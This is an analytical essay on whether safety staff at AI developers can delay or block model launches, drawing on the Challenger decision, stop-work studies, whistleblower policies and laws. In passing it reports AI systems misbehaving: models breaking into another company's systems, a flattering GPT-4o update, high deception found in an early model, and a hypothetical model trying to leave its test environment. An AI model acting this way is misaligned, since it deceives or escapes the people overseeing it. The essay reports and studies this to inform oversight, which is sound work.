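Suppose the company in the invented example gives its testing lead a separate budget, a boss outside research and the right to delay the launch. On Thursday she still has to decide whether to use that right, and she has several reasons not to.

A delay would waste weeks of work by colleagues she likes. Her evidence is uncertain, since the automated scores and the two biologists disagree. The product head may ask her to prove that the model is dangerous, which she can't do. If she expects the chief executive to overrule her, she may save her objection for a dispute she can win rather than use up goodwill for nothing. She has these reasons not to stop work even if she doesn't fear retaliation.

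The burden of proof alone can determine whether a staff member stops a launch. Suppose proof requires 95% certainty, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold. If the company holds a model until someone proves it is below the threshold, she stops the launch, because she is only 70% sure that it is. If the company launches unless someone proves the model is above the threshold, she lets the launch go ahead. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for every estimate between 5% and 95%.

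### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the previous evening from documents and testimony.

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and a leak of hot gas through a joint could destroy the shuttle. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. They feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joints too slowly. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past the first ring than on any other flight.

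At about 8.45 that evening, they presented their charts by telephone to NASA managers at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

NASA's managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled". Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, thought the data did not justify the conclusion. By his own account, he also argued that night that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. The evidence was open to dispute, because some soot had also got past the seals on a launch at 75°F. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the seals, to quantify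 his concern, he said he couldn't.

Yet Hardy also said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. Thiokol's managers therefore had something close to a veto, which they could have used just by repeating their recommendation not to launch.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion in Utah lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers.

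At about 11 o'clock, Kilminster told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

In Robert Kahn's terms, Lund had an interrole conflict, and Mason settled it by telling him which role to drop. Lund put more weight on the burden of proof. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready. Lund testified that on that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that this demand was unreasonable. Five of the six booster joints held during the launch, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

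The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of engineering facts. Their version is hardly more reassuring, since it would mean the managers gave up a sound objection under little pressure.

More senior NASA officials could have stopped the launch but never heard about the dispute. Mulloy called the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought his own level of management had resolved the problem. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known, but it would have been hard for him to say otherwise after the disaster.

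### Warning signs that become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to how NASA had handled earlier flights (Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* introduces the study). In her account, boosters came back with damaged seals, engineers and managers studied the damage and judged it tolerable, and similar damage on later flights then seemed less alarming. She called this the normalization of deviance, and found that managers mostly did not break rules on purpose.

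Some of the Presidential Commission's own evidence supports her. Its chapter on the history of the joint describes how managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In July 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the seals, then waived it for six flights in a row. His office did not classify the O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never sent Aldrich the reports an anomaly required.

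The commission judged the managers more severely than Vaughan did. It concluded that they had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre.

People who have come to see a warning sign as normal have no reason to use their power to stop work. An AI model's attempt to leave its test environment might cause alarm the first time and be logged as routine by the tenth. But gradual acceptance explains the earlier shuttle flights better than it explains the evening before the Challenger launch. The engineers recognised the danger that evening and told their managers, who had the power to act on the warning and did not use it.

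### How often workers stop a job

Many companies in oil drilling, construction and other dangerous industries let any worker halt a job that looks unsafe, a policy called stop-work authority.

Staff with the power to stop work do not always use it. In 2010 the RAD Group, a training consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 employees, two-thirds of them in oil and gas services, across 14 countries. *Employees intervene in only 2 of 5 observed unsafe acts* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011) reports that employees saw about three unsafe acts a week and stepped in 39% of the time. Yet 97% had a company policy that allowed them to stop unsafe work, according to *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011), which covers the same survey.

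When the survey asked employees why they stayed silent, about a quarter said that the other person would become angry or defensive, and about a fifth said that it would make no difference. These concerns were partly justified. Colleagues reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%, and they carried on regardless after about one in five. Employees did not name discouragement by supervisors as a main reason for staying silent. They stepped in more often, 62% of the time, when they also recorded the act under a formal observation programme. Recording may encourage people to speak up, but people who have already spoken up may also be more willing to fill in the form.

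These figures need some caution because employees described their own behaviour, and the consultancy that concluded they needed better skills sells training in those skills. The survey also covered mostly small interventions, such as correcting a colleague, which is a much smaller step than halting a whole operation. *Recognizing inhibiting forces can help employees intervene in unsafe acts* (Maldonado, 2014) summarises a conference talk three years later in which Ron Ragain of the RAD Group added production pressure, deference to authority and the presence of bystanders to the reasons for silence, but he gave no figures for how much each matters.

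Pressure from managers is more prominent in Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* (2026), a survey of 501 union members who worked in offshore oil and gas. A quarter said management pressed workers not to raise safety issues, compared with 16% in a broader survey of Australian workers. About 26% said their employer did not follow its own safety procedures, compared with 10% in the broader survey. The respondents chose to take part, and the unions were campaigning for stronger safety laws, so the true gaps may be smaller.

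Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) report very different behavior in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* Havinga spent three months at a water utility and rode along with six repair crews. Operators who worked alone handed at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew. A crew stopped at least one job on more than half of the days he observed, and nobody treated this as unusual.

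The difference arises partly because Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew did not finish as planned, including jobs that needed a bigger crew or would have run past the end of the shift. The operators did not think of stopping as a safety decision, which may be why they stopped so easily. They did not have to accuse anyone or justify themselves to the dispatchers, and they knew that another crew would finish the work.

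Written rules stopped work much less often. Nearly every crew said its safety checklists contained items that were impossible to follow. Stopping over these items would have achieved nothing, since the next crew would have faced the same problem. Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop only one job, which was on railway land and could resume once the company arranged for a rail observer. The operator remembered that rule without opening the checklist.

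Crews were more reluctant to stop when a customer had no water, when they had already dug a hole, or when no other crew was free. They also worried about leaving work for colleagues, especially at the most remote depot, where they heard what had happened to the jobs they handed over.

The testing lead faces all of these pressures a week before a launch. Customers are waiting, the company has already spent heavily on the model, and nobody else can take over her tests. If this comparison holds, she would find it easier to act if she could propose something other than a halt, such as releasing the model to a few trusted partners while she finished testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models to selected partners first. But a limited release could become the usual compromise, even for a model that should not be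 released to anyone outside the company.

Specialists also disagree about whether frequent stops are a good sign. Bertolet argues in the trade magazine Safety+Health that if workers often use stop-work authority, the workplace has a larger problem, and that the authority can unfairly shift responsibility onto employees. Havinga and colleagues similarly argue that such policies let a company hold a worker to account for not stopping a job that ends in an accident. An AI developer could do the same to its testing lead by giving her the power to block a launch, pressing her not to use it, and blaming her if the launch goes badly.

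### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

The most fully documented slowdown at an AI developer was at OpenAI, after models it was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI first paused use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

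On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company promised more testing before any release and slower development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold, so the burden of proof favoured caution.

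OpenAI's slowdown went beyond the two-week pause in reinforcement learning it announced on 18 August. Staff were studying the models' behaviour in smaller runs before starting the largest planned one. Many workloads involving Astra also remained paused until they met stricter security requirements, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. It acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

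OpenAI did not say who had pressed for the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the measures were not simply a reaction to the July incident. The slowdown is good evidence that a leading developer will accept expensive delays, but it is no evidence that a member of the safety staff can impose one.

Outsiders can't easily check the reason for a pause either. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business site Yicai, Liu (2026) reports that some online commenters suspect companies could use safety to explain away a disappointing training run. At the time, OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were unhappy with the company's growth. This commercial pressure made a pause more costly, which counts in favour of the company's explanation,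 but it also gave the company more reason to hide a technical setback. Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

The 30-minute rule in the same statement most directly changes what staff have to do, because they must pause flagged activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes, so a suspicious run could continue for about an hour after the monitoring system first detects it.

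This rule reverses the burden of proof that Lund accepted in 1986. Uncertain evidence is now a reason to pause a run, and an employee who pauses one is following a procedure, so colleagues have less reason to resent her. The other deterrents remain. OpenAI has not said whether a senior manager can restart a run over the staff's objections, or how often staff have paused one.

False alarms could also weaken the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system sends 100 of these alerts a month, two of them real, and that staff clear 90 within half an hour. They would then pause ten runs, at least eight of them unnecessarily. After a few such months, researchers might press for quicker verdicts, and staff could start clearing alerts that they had judged only "probably" false, not "conclusively" so.

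### When safety advice delayed a release, and when it didn't

Few other cases at AI developers are supported by documents or major news reports. In April 2023 the New York Times reported that two Google reviewers had recommended against releasing the chatbot Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that a director had removed the recommendation from the reviewers' report and played down the risks. The director said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, and that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead with an experiment. Google had released Bard in March. If she is right, the reviewers had misunderstood their mandate, and the case would involve role ambiguity as well as an overruling.

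OpenAI has described overriding its own testers. In April 2025 it released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it withdrew the update within days. In May the company said that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because automated evaluations and user trials looked good. It called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such impressions, even when the measurements looked good.

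Like Boisjoly, the GPT-4o testers could not quantify what worried them. The stakes were far lower, but the case is unusually clear because the company admits that it received the warning and decided not to act on it.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found a high rate of deception in an early version and advised against releasing that version inside or outside the company. Anthropic did further work and released a later version. The system card does not establish that the advice delayed the launch, and the public would not have known about the advice if Anthropic had left it out.

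Most successes of this kind probably stay hidden. If a tester persuades a training team to fix a fault early, the public sees only a better model. If she wins a three-week delay before the company has announced a release date, nobody outside notices. No investigation follows because no harm occurred, and her colleagues are usually bound by confidentiality.

Failures are more likely to become public, because employees have a reason to talk to reporters when managers ignore their advice. The New York Times relied on internal emails for its account of the cybersecurity concerns that OpenAI staff raised before the July incident. Companies can choose which delays to announce. Amodei's pause at Anthropic in November 2026 is well known because he wrote an essay about it.

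A count of blocked releases would reveal little about whether staff are willing to use their power to stop work. If a research team knows that the testing lead will block a faulty model, it may fix the faults first, so she never has to block it. A tester who is too intimidated to object will also have blocked nothing. In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That may be true, but outsiders would also have seen no pause if staff had asked for one and managers had refused.

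A developer could make these situations easier to tell apart by recording every request for more time, further tests or a halt, along with who decided on it and what happened next. If staff made 40 requests in a year and managers granted 30, managers would evidently be taking staff advice seriously, although the ten refusals might include the most important requests. If staff made no requests, an outside reviewer would have good reason to interview them in private.

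## Whether staff who object are protected

The testing lead will tell an outside reviewer more in a private interview if she believes that her employer can't punish her for being frank. Her confidence will depend on the law, what she has signed, and what the company has promised. Until May 2024, even people who had left OpenAI could lose a great deal of money by speaking out.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

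OpenAI pays employees partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, over time. For years it asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company. Vox, which first reported the terms on 17 May 2024, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

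The secrecy clause kept the threat from becoming known, because people who had signed could not warn colleagues who were about to resign. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, traces the practice back to about 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 and refused to sign because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. A confidentiality agreement from when he joined still bound him, so he was not free to tell everything he knew.

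Sam Altman apologised the day after the Vox report and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Gizmodo relays a later Vox report that he and other senior executives had signed documents containing the threat. In a 23 May memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles (2024), OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". The company also released most of them from the ban on criticism, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports. The exceptions were people whose agreements barred both sides from criticising each other. OpenAI says that it never took anyone's equity, but it had little need to because nearly everyone had signed.

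Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included a ban on criticism in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had been removing the ban since 1 June and would not enforce it in earlier agreements.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI developers to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Developers have made progress on the first two requests, but there has been none on the last in the United States, where the new AI laws and bills protect reports to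 managers and officials but not to journalists.

A month later, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* quotes the company's reply that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports. The SEC has not announced any action.

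### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic has a policy for staff who suspect a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company first published it in December 2025 and posted a revision on 24 March 2026, after releasing the revision internally in February, according to Anthropic's log of changes. Staff can report anonymously through a platform run by an outside firm, NAVEX. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two channels for other purposes, an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

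Anthropic promises not to retaliate against people who report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy, or against employees who refuse work they believe would breach it. The Responsible Scaling Officer investigates reports by default, but the person making a report can name another leader instead. The board receives updates every quarter.

The February revision also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, without triggering an investigation. This is useful for a tester who is unsure how to read a rule and doesn't want to accuse anyone, but she may come away thinking she has reported a problem when nobody is looking into it.

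A complaint about the officer is the hardest test of this arrangement. Suppose the testing lead works at Anthropic and believes the officer approved a Risk Report after someone had removed results that the policy requires. If she uses the default route, her report goes to the officer she is accusing. In the December version, complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the officer.

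The option to name someone else helps if she knows about it and can think of a suitable person. But any executive she names probably reports to the chief executive, who helped make the decision. The board would hear of her complaint in its next quarterly update, which could be three months away and well after the launch. A direct route to the outside directors on the board's safety and risk committee would suit this kind of complaint better.

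### What OpenAI and the other developers publish

OpenAI's policy is broader. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) required a safety report to be about a violation of the law or company policy. The version of 12 January 2026 adds a category called "AI Safety Concerns", which OpenAI (2026) defines as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Weak safeguards and gaps in the launch process count, so an employee can object to a release without alleging that anyone broke a rule.

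OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. If an employee reports misconduct, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. If she reports a safety concern, the compliance team discusses it with experts, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. They ask whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They may then conclude that the matter is a business decision made by the proper people, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

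This review could still help the testing lead. If someone had moved the two biologists' results to an appendix that the executives never read, she could show that the executives lacked information, and they might reconsider. If they had read the results and approved the release anyway, she probably couldn't change the decision. OpenAI asks staff in that position to consider whether the decision was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. It tells them that if it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

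AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. It credits OpenAI for giving the compliance team the central role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the earlier channels ran through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. But AIWI found no description of how independent the compliance team is, no route of appeal, and no wording that clearly makes the promise not to retaliate enforceable in court.

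Other Western developers had published much less by January 2026. The scores in the table are out of 10 and come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Developer | What it had published by January 2026 | Score, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fragments | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | Its full policy | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | 4.7 |
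| Meta | Fragments | 2.2 |
| xAI | Fragments | 1.0 |

Alibaba scored 0.5, and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored zero. The scores predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's rewrite. Some companies described their policies in answers to a survey, so they earned points for policies that outsiders can't read. That may be how Google DeepMind came first.

AI developers have resisted outside pressure on whistleblower protection. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that disclosures could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, a company it has not named sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

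### What the law covers

Most US employees work "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissal for some reasons, most often for reporting an illegal act. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this focus on illegal acts suits AI poorly, because many of the most serious risks are not yet illegal.

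California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further for some staff. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for employees (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Its new whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as the testing lead. They probably don't cover a salesperson who comes across the same danger, although California's general whistleblower law would protect him if he reported a breach of the law.

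To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer violates the act if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

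Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report. AIWI could not find the monthly updates or quarterly briefings in OpenAI's January policy, though the company may provide them in practice.

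In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If someone who reported a breach suffers harm at work, the employer must prove it acted for another reason. The directive can also protect a disclosure to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. Because national laws put the directive into effect, it mainly helps people who work in Europe, and few of the employees who test the leading American models work there.

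New York's broadest protection comes from section 740 of its general labour law, not from the RAISE Act (its law on advanced AI models, due to take effect on 1 January 2027). Section 740 covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

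A federal bill would extend a similar standard to AI staff across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in Congress in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images. The defence bill was apparently still before the armed services committees in early October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent them its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

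Under the bill, an employee would only have to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. She could win back her job and twice her lost pay, and the company could not force the dispute into private arbitration. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list gaps that matter to safety staff. It does not expressly protect employees' equity, or employees who refuse an order they believe is illegal. It also leaves out people who test a model for an independent organisation, a group that could include some of the outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

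Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a rival draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It contains whistleblower protections but would also override some state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It could override SB 53's protections for employees, depending on the final wording.

### A lawful release that a tester thinks unwise

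Suppose the company in the invented example follows every rule. The model scores just under the capability threshold, and the executives read the biologists' results and approve the launch. The testing lead still thinks the launch is a mistake and tells the chief executive so in writing. A month later, she loses her job. The table shows how much each protection would help her if it applied where she works.

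| Protection | Would it cover her? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Possibly | Reasonable cause to believe there is a danger on a catastrophic scale |
| EU directive | Probably not | A breach, or a reasonable suspicion of one |
| New York labour law | Possibly | A substantial and specific danger, of any size |
| Federal bill, if it passes | Possibly | A similar danger, and perhaps proof that the company failed to respond appropriately |
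| Anthropic's policy on breaches | No | A suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI's policy | Yes | Whether she can enforce the company's promise |

Under SB 53, her protection would depend heavily on how she worded her objection. If she wrote that the model could help someone kill hundreds of people, and cited the biologists' results, she would have a fair claim. If she wrote that five days of testing were too few to know, her claim would be weaker, because she would be describing a lack of knowledge rather than a danger. The second statement may be more accurate. The law therefore gives her a reason to sound more certain than she is, and executives may discount her objection because of this incentive.

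Nor does the act specify how likely the danger must be, and a court might not call a 3% chance of catastrophe substantial.

The federal bill's phrase about the company's response could cause her further trouble. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete it because an employer could claim that almost any response was appropriate. Here, the company could easily make that claim because its executives read and discussed the results.

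Her position would be even weaker if she had refused to sign the report instead of objecting in writing. California protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but this launch is legal. SB 53 would not protect her for giving her story to a newspaper, and doing so might break her confidentiality agreement. Alex Turner had the same difficulty at Google DeepMind, since nothing suggests that the Pentagon contract he opposed was illegal.

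### Whether legal protection works

According to AIWI, about 75% of successful whistleblowers in SEC cases had first reported inside their company, but 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group, those who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC (95/75 divided by 5/25).

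The true difference could be much smaller. The figures describe different groups, and some people probably went to the SEC because their employer had already punished them for an internal report. A company also finds it hard to punish an informant it can't identify. Even so, the figures are a warning for AI developers, which encourage staff to raise safety concerns internally first. AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally.

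*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. In 82% of the cases where a named employee exposed the fraud, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing important duties as a result. These were major scandals, so the share is probably lower among people who raise smaller concerns.

The same study found no sign that more employees of listed companies came forward after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave them new protection against retaliation. Financial rewards seemed to matter more. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The federal AI bill offers compensation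 for retaliation but no reward.

Protection may have had little effect partly because few employees won. Richard Moberly, a law professor, analysed more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, and 6.5% of those who appealed won on appeal. Officials often rejected complaints because the employee or the report fell outside the law's definitions. Gitau and colleagues add that the Department of Labor dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary that was not itself listed. Some of the complaints may have been unfounded, but these results suggest that the definition of a "covered employee" in SB 53 could decide many cases before anyone considers whether the company retaliated.

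It can also be very hard to establish why someone lost a job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety a few weeks earlier. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation, and the timing alone can't show which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that coworkers will draw their own conclusions.

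### The nuclear industry's rule

A US rule in force since 1982, 10 CFR 50.7, bars nuclear plant owners and their contractors from punishing an employee for reporting a possible safety violation to the employer or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It also protects an employee who refuses to do something unlawful, as long as she has told the employer why it is unlawful, and a contract can't take these rights away.

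Two agencies enforce the protection. The Department of Labor can order the company to reinstate and compensate the employee, and the NRC can fine the company or act against its licence. The federal AI bill provides only for reinstatement and compensation, and a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could regard even double back pay as a minor expense. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

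The rule did not prevent a serious failure at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Employees there complained of retaliation for years, and one engineer, George Galatis, took his concerns about the handling of spent fuel to the NRC after his managers resisted them. The NRC's own reviewers found that Millstone had long been hostile to dissent. In October 1996, 14 years after the rule took effect, the agency ordered the plant's owner to overhaul how it handled safety concerns and to pay for an independent organisation to oversee this. All three reactors were shut down at the time, and the owner needed the NRC's consent to restart them.

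Individual complaints had not ended retaliation at the Millstone nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made progress when it treated retaliation as a problem across the whole workplace and could keep the plant closed until the owner had dealt with it. No American regulator has comparable power over an AI developer. The number of complaints, like the number of blocked releases, is a poor guide to whether staff feel free to object.

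### Disagreement, and retaliation that leaves no record

Like most of the laws and policies above, the nuclear rule mainly protects people who report violations. It offers little protection to an engineer who thinks a design is legal but unwise. Safety staff at AI developers are likely to disagree with their managers mostly about judgements, such as how much weight to give an ambiguous result, and in those cases they may have no violation to report.

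The NRC has a separate procedure for its own staff who disagree with a technical or policy decision. They can file a "differing professional opinion" without accusing anyone of misconduct. A panel of three normally reviews it, including one member from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides and has to give reasons, and the employee can appeal.

An AI developer could adopt something similar fairly easily. The testing lead would submit her objection before the launch, a panel that included someone she trusted would examine the biologists' results, and the chief executive would have to answer the panel in writing. He could still launch, but she would not need to exaggerate the danger or find a breach to be heard, and a later investigator could see what he knew. The panel would have to finish within days, because a review that took months would come too late for most releases.

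No procedure of this kind protects her from less visible punishment. After she objects, the research head might stop inviting her to the meetings where his team plans tests for the next model, while leaving her title and salary unchanged. Six months later she would know less about the model and have less influence on it, and he could truthfully write in her annual review that she contributed less than before.

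Some rules cover this. The EU directive lists ostracism and negative performance assessments among the retaliation it forbids. OpenAI's policy mentions a pattern of intentionally isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how a manager would probably describe the review. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), a discrimination case, the US Supreme Court ruled that retaliation includes any act that might well deter a reasonable employee from complaining. The justices thought that leaving someone out of an ordinary lunch would usually be trivial, but that excluding her from a weekly training lunch important to her career could qualify. A planning meeting for the next model seems closer to the training lunch, but she would still have to prove why her invitations stopped.

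Retaliation may also come months after an employee objects. To check for it, OpenAI may contact an employee 30 to 45 days after closing a misconduct case, but its policy has no such step for safety concerns. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, but a poor annual review could easily come later than that.

A company that wanted to detect quiet retaliation could track the pay, ratings and duties of everyone who had raised a formal concern, and compare them with those of similar colleagues for about two years. Suppose one in five employees normally gets a poor rating. If five out of ten people who had raised concerns got one, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only about 3% of the time. The company would still need someone outside the managers' reporting line to check whether the ten employees'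 work had declined.

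## How hiring, pay and turnover affect safety teams

A testing lead who is left out of planning meetings can quit rather than stay and argue. People with her skills are scarce, so a rival company might well hire her within weeks. Her employer would then choose her successor, who might be less inclined to object. A safety team's ability to resist pressure therefore depends partly on who joins it, what they earn and who leaves.

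### How many people work on safety

The main AI developers don't publish the size of their technical safety teams. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time researchers and engineers worked in these teams. Its definition covered work such as alignment testing, dangerous-capability testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no number, and Google DeepMind left the question blank. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, "10+". It had reported 20 to 30 people for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), but that answer included its evaluation and post-training teams, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left.

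The best figure for several developers together comes from a March column in Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), and Olson called it a rough estimate. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, puts her count at about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Mentat objects that the count has no definition of a safety job, even though alignment research, policy work and content moderation are very different.

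Nobody seems to have published safety staff as a share of research staff. Assuming all 373 safety staff did research, they would make up about 14% of research staff if a quarter of those 11,000 employees did research, and about 7% if half did.

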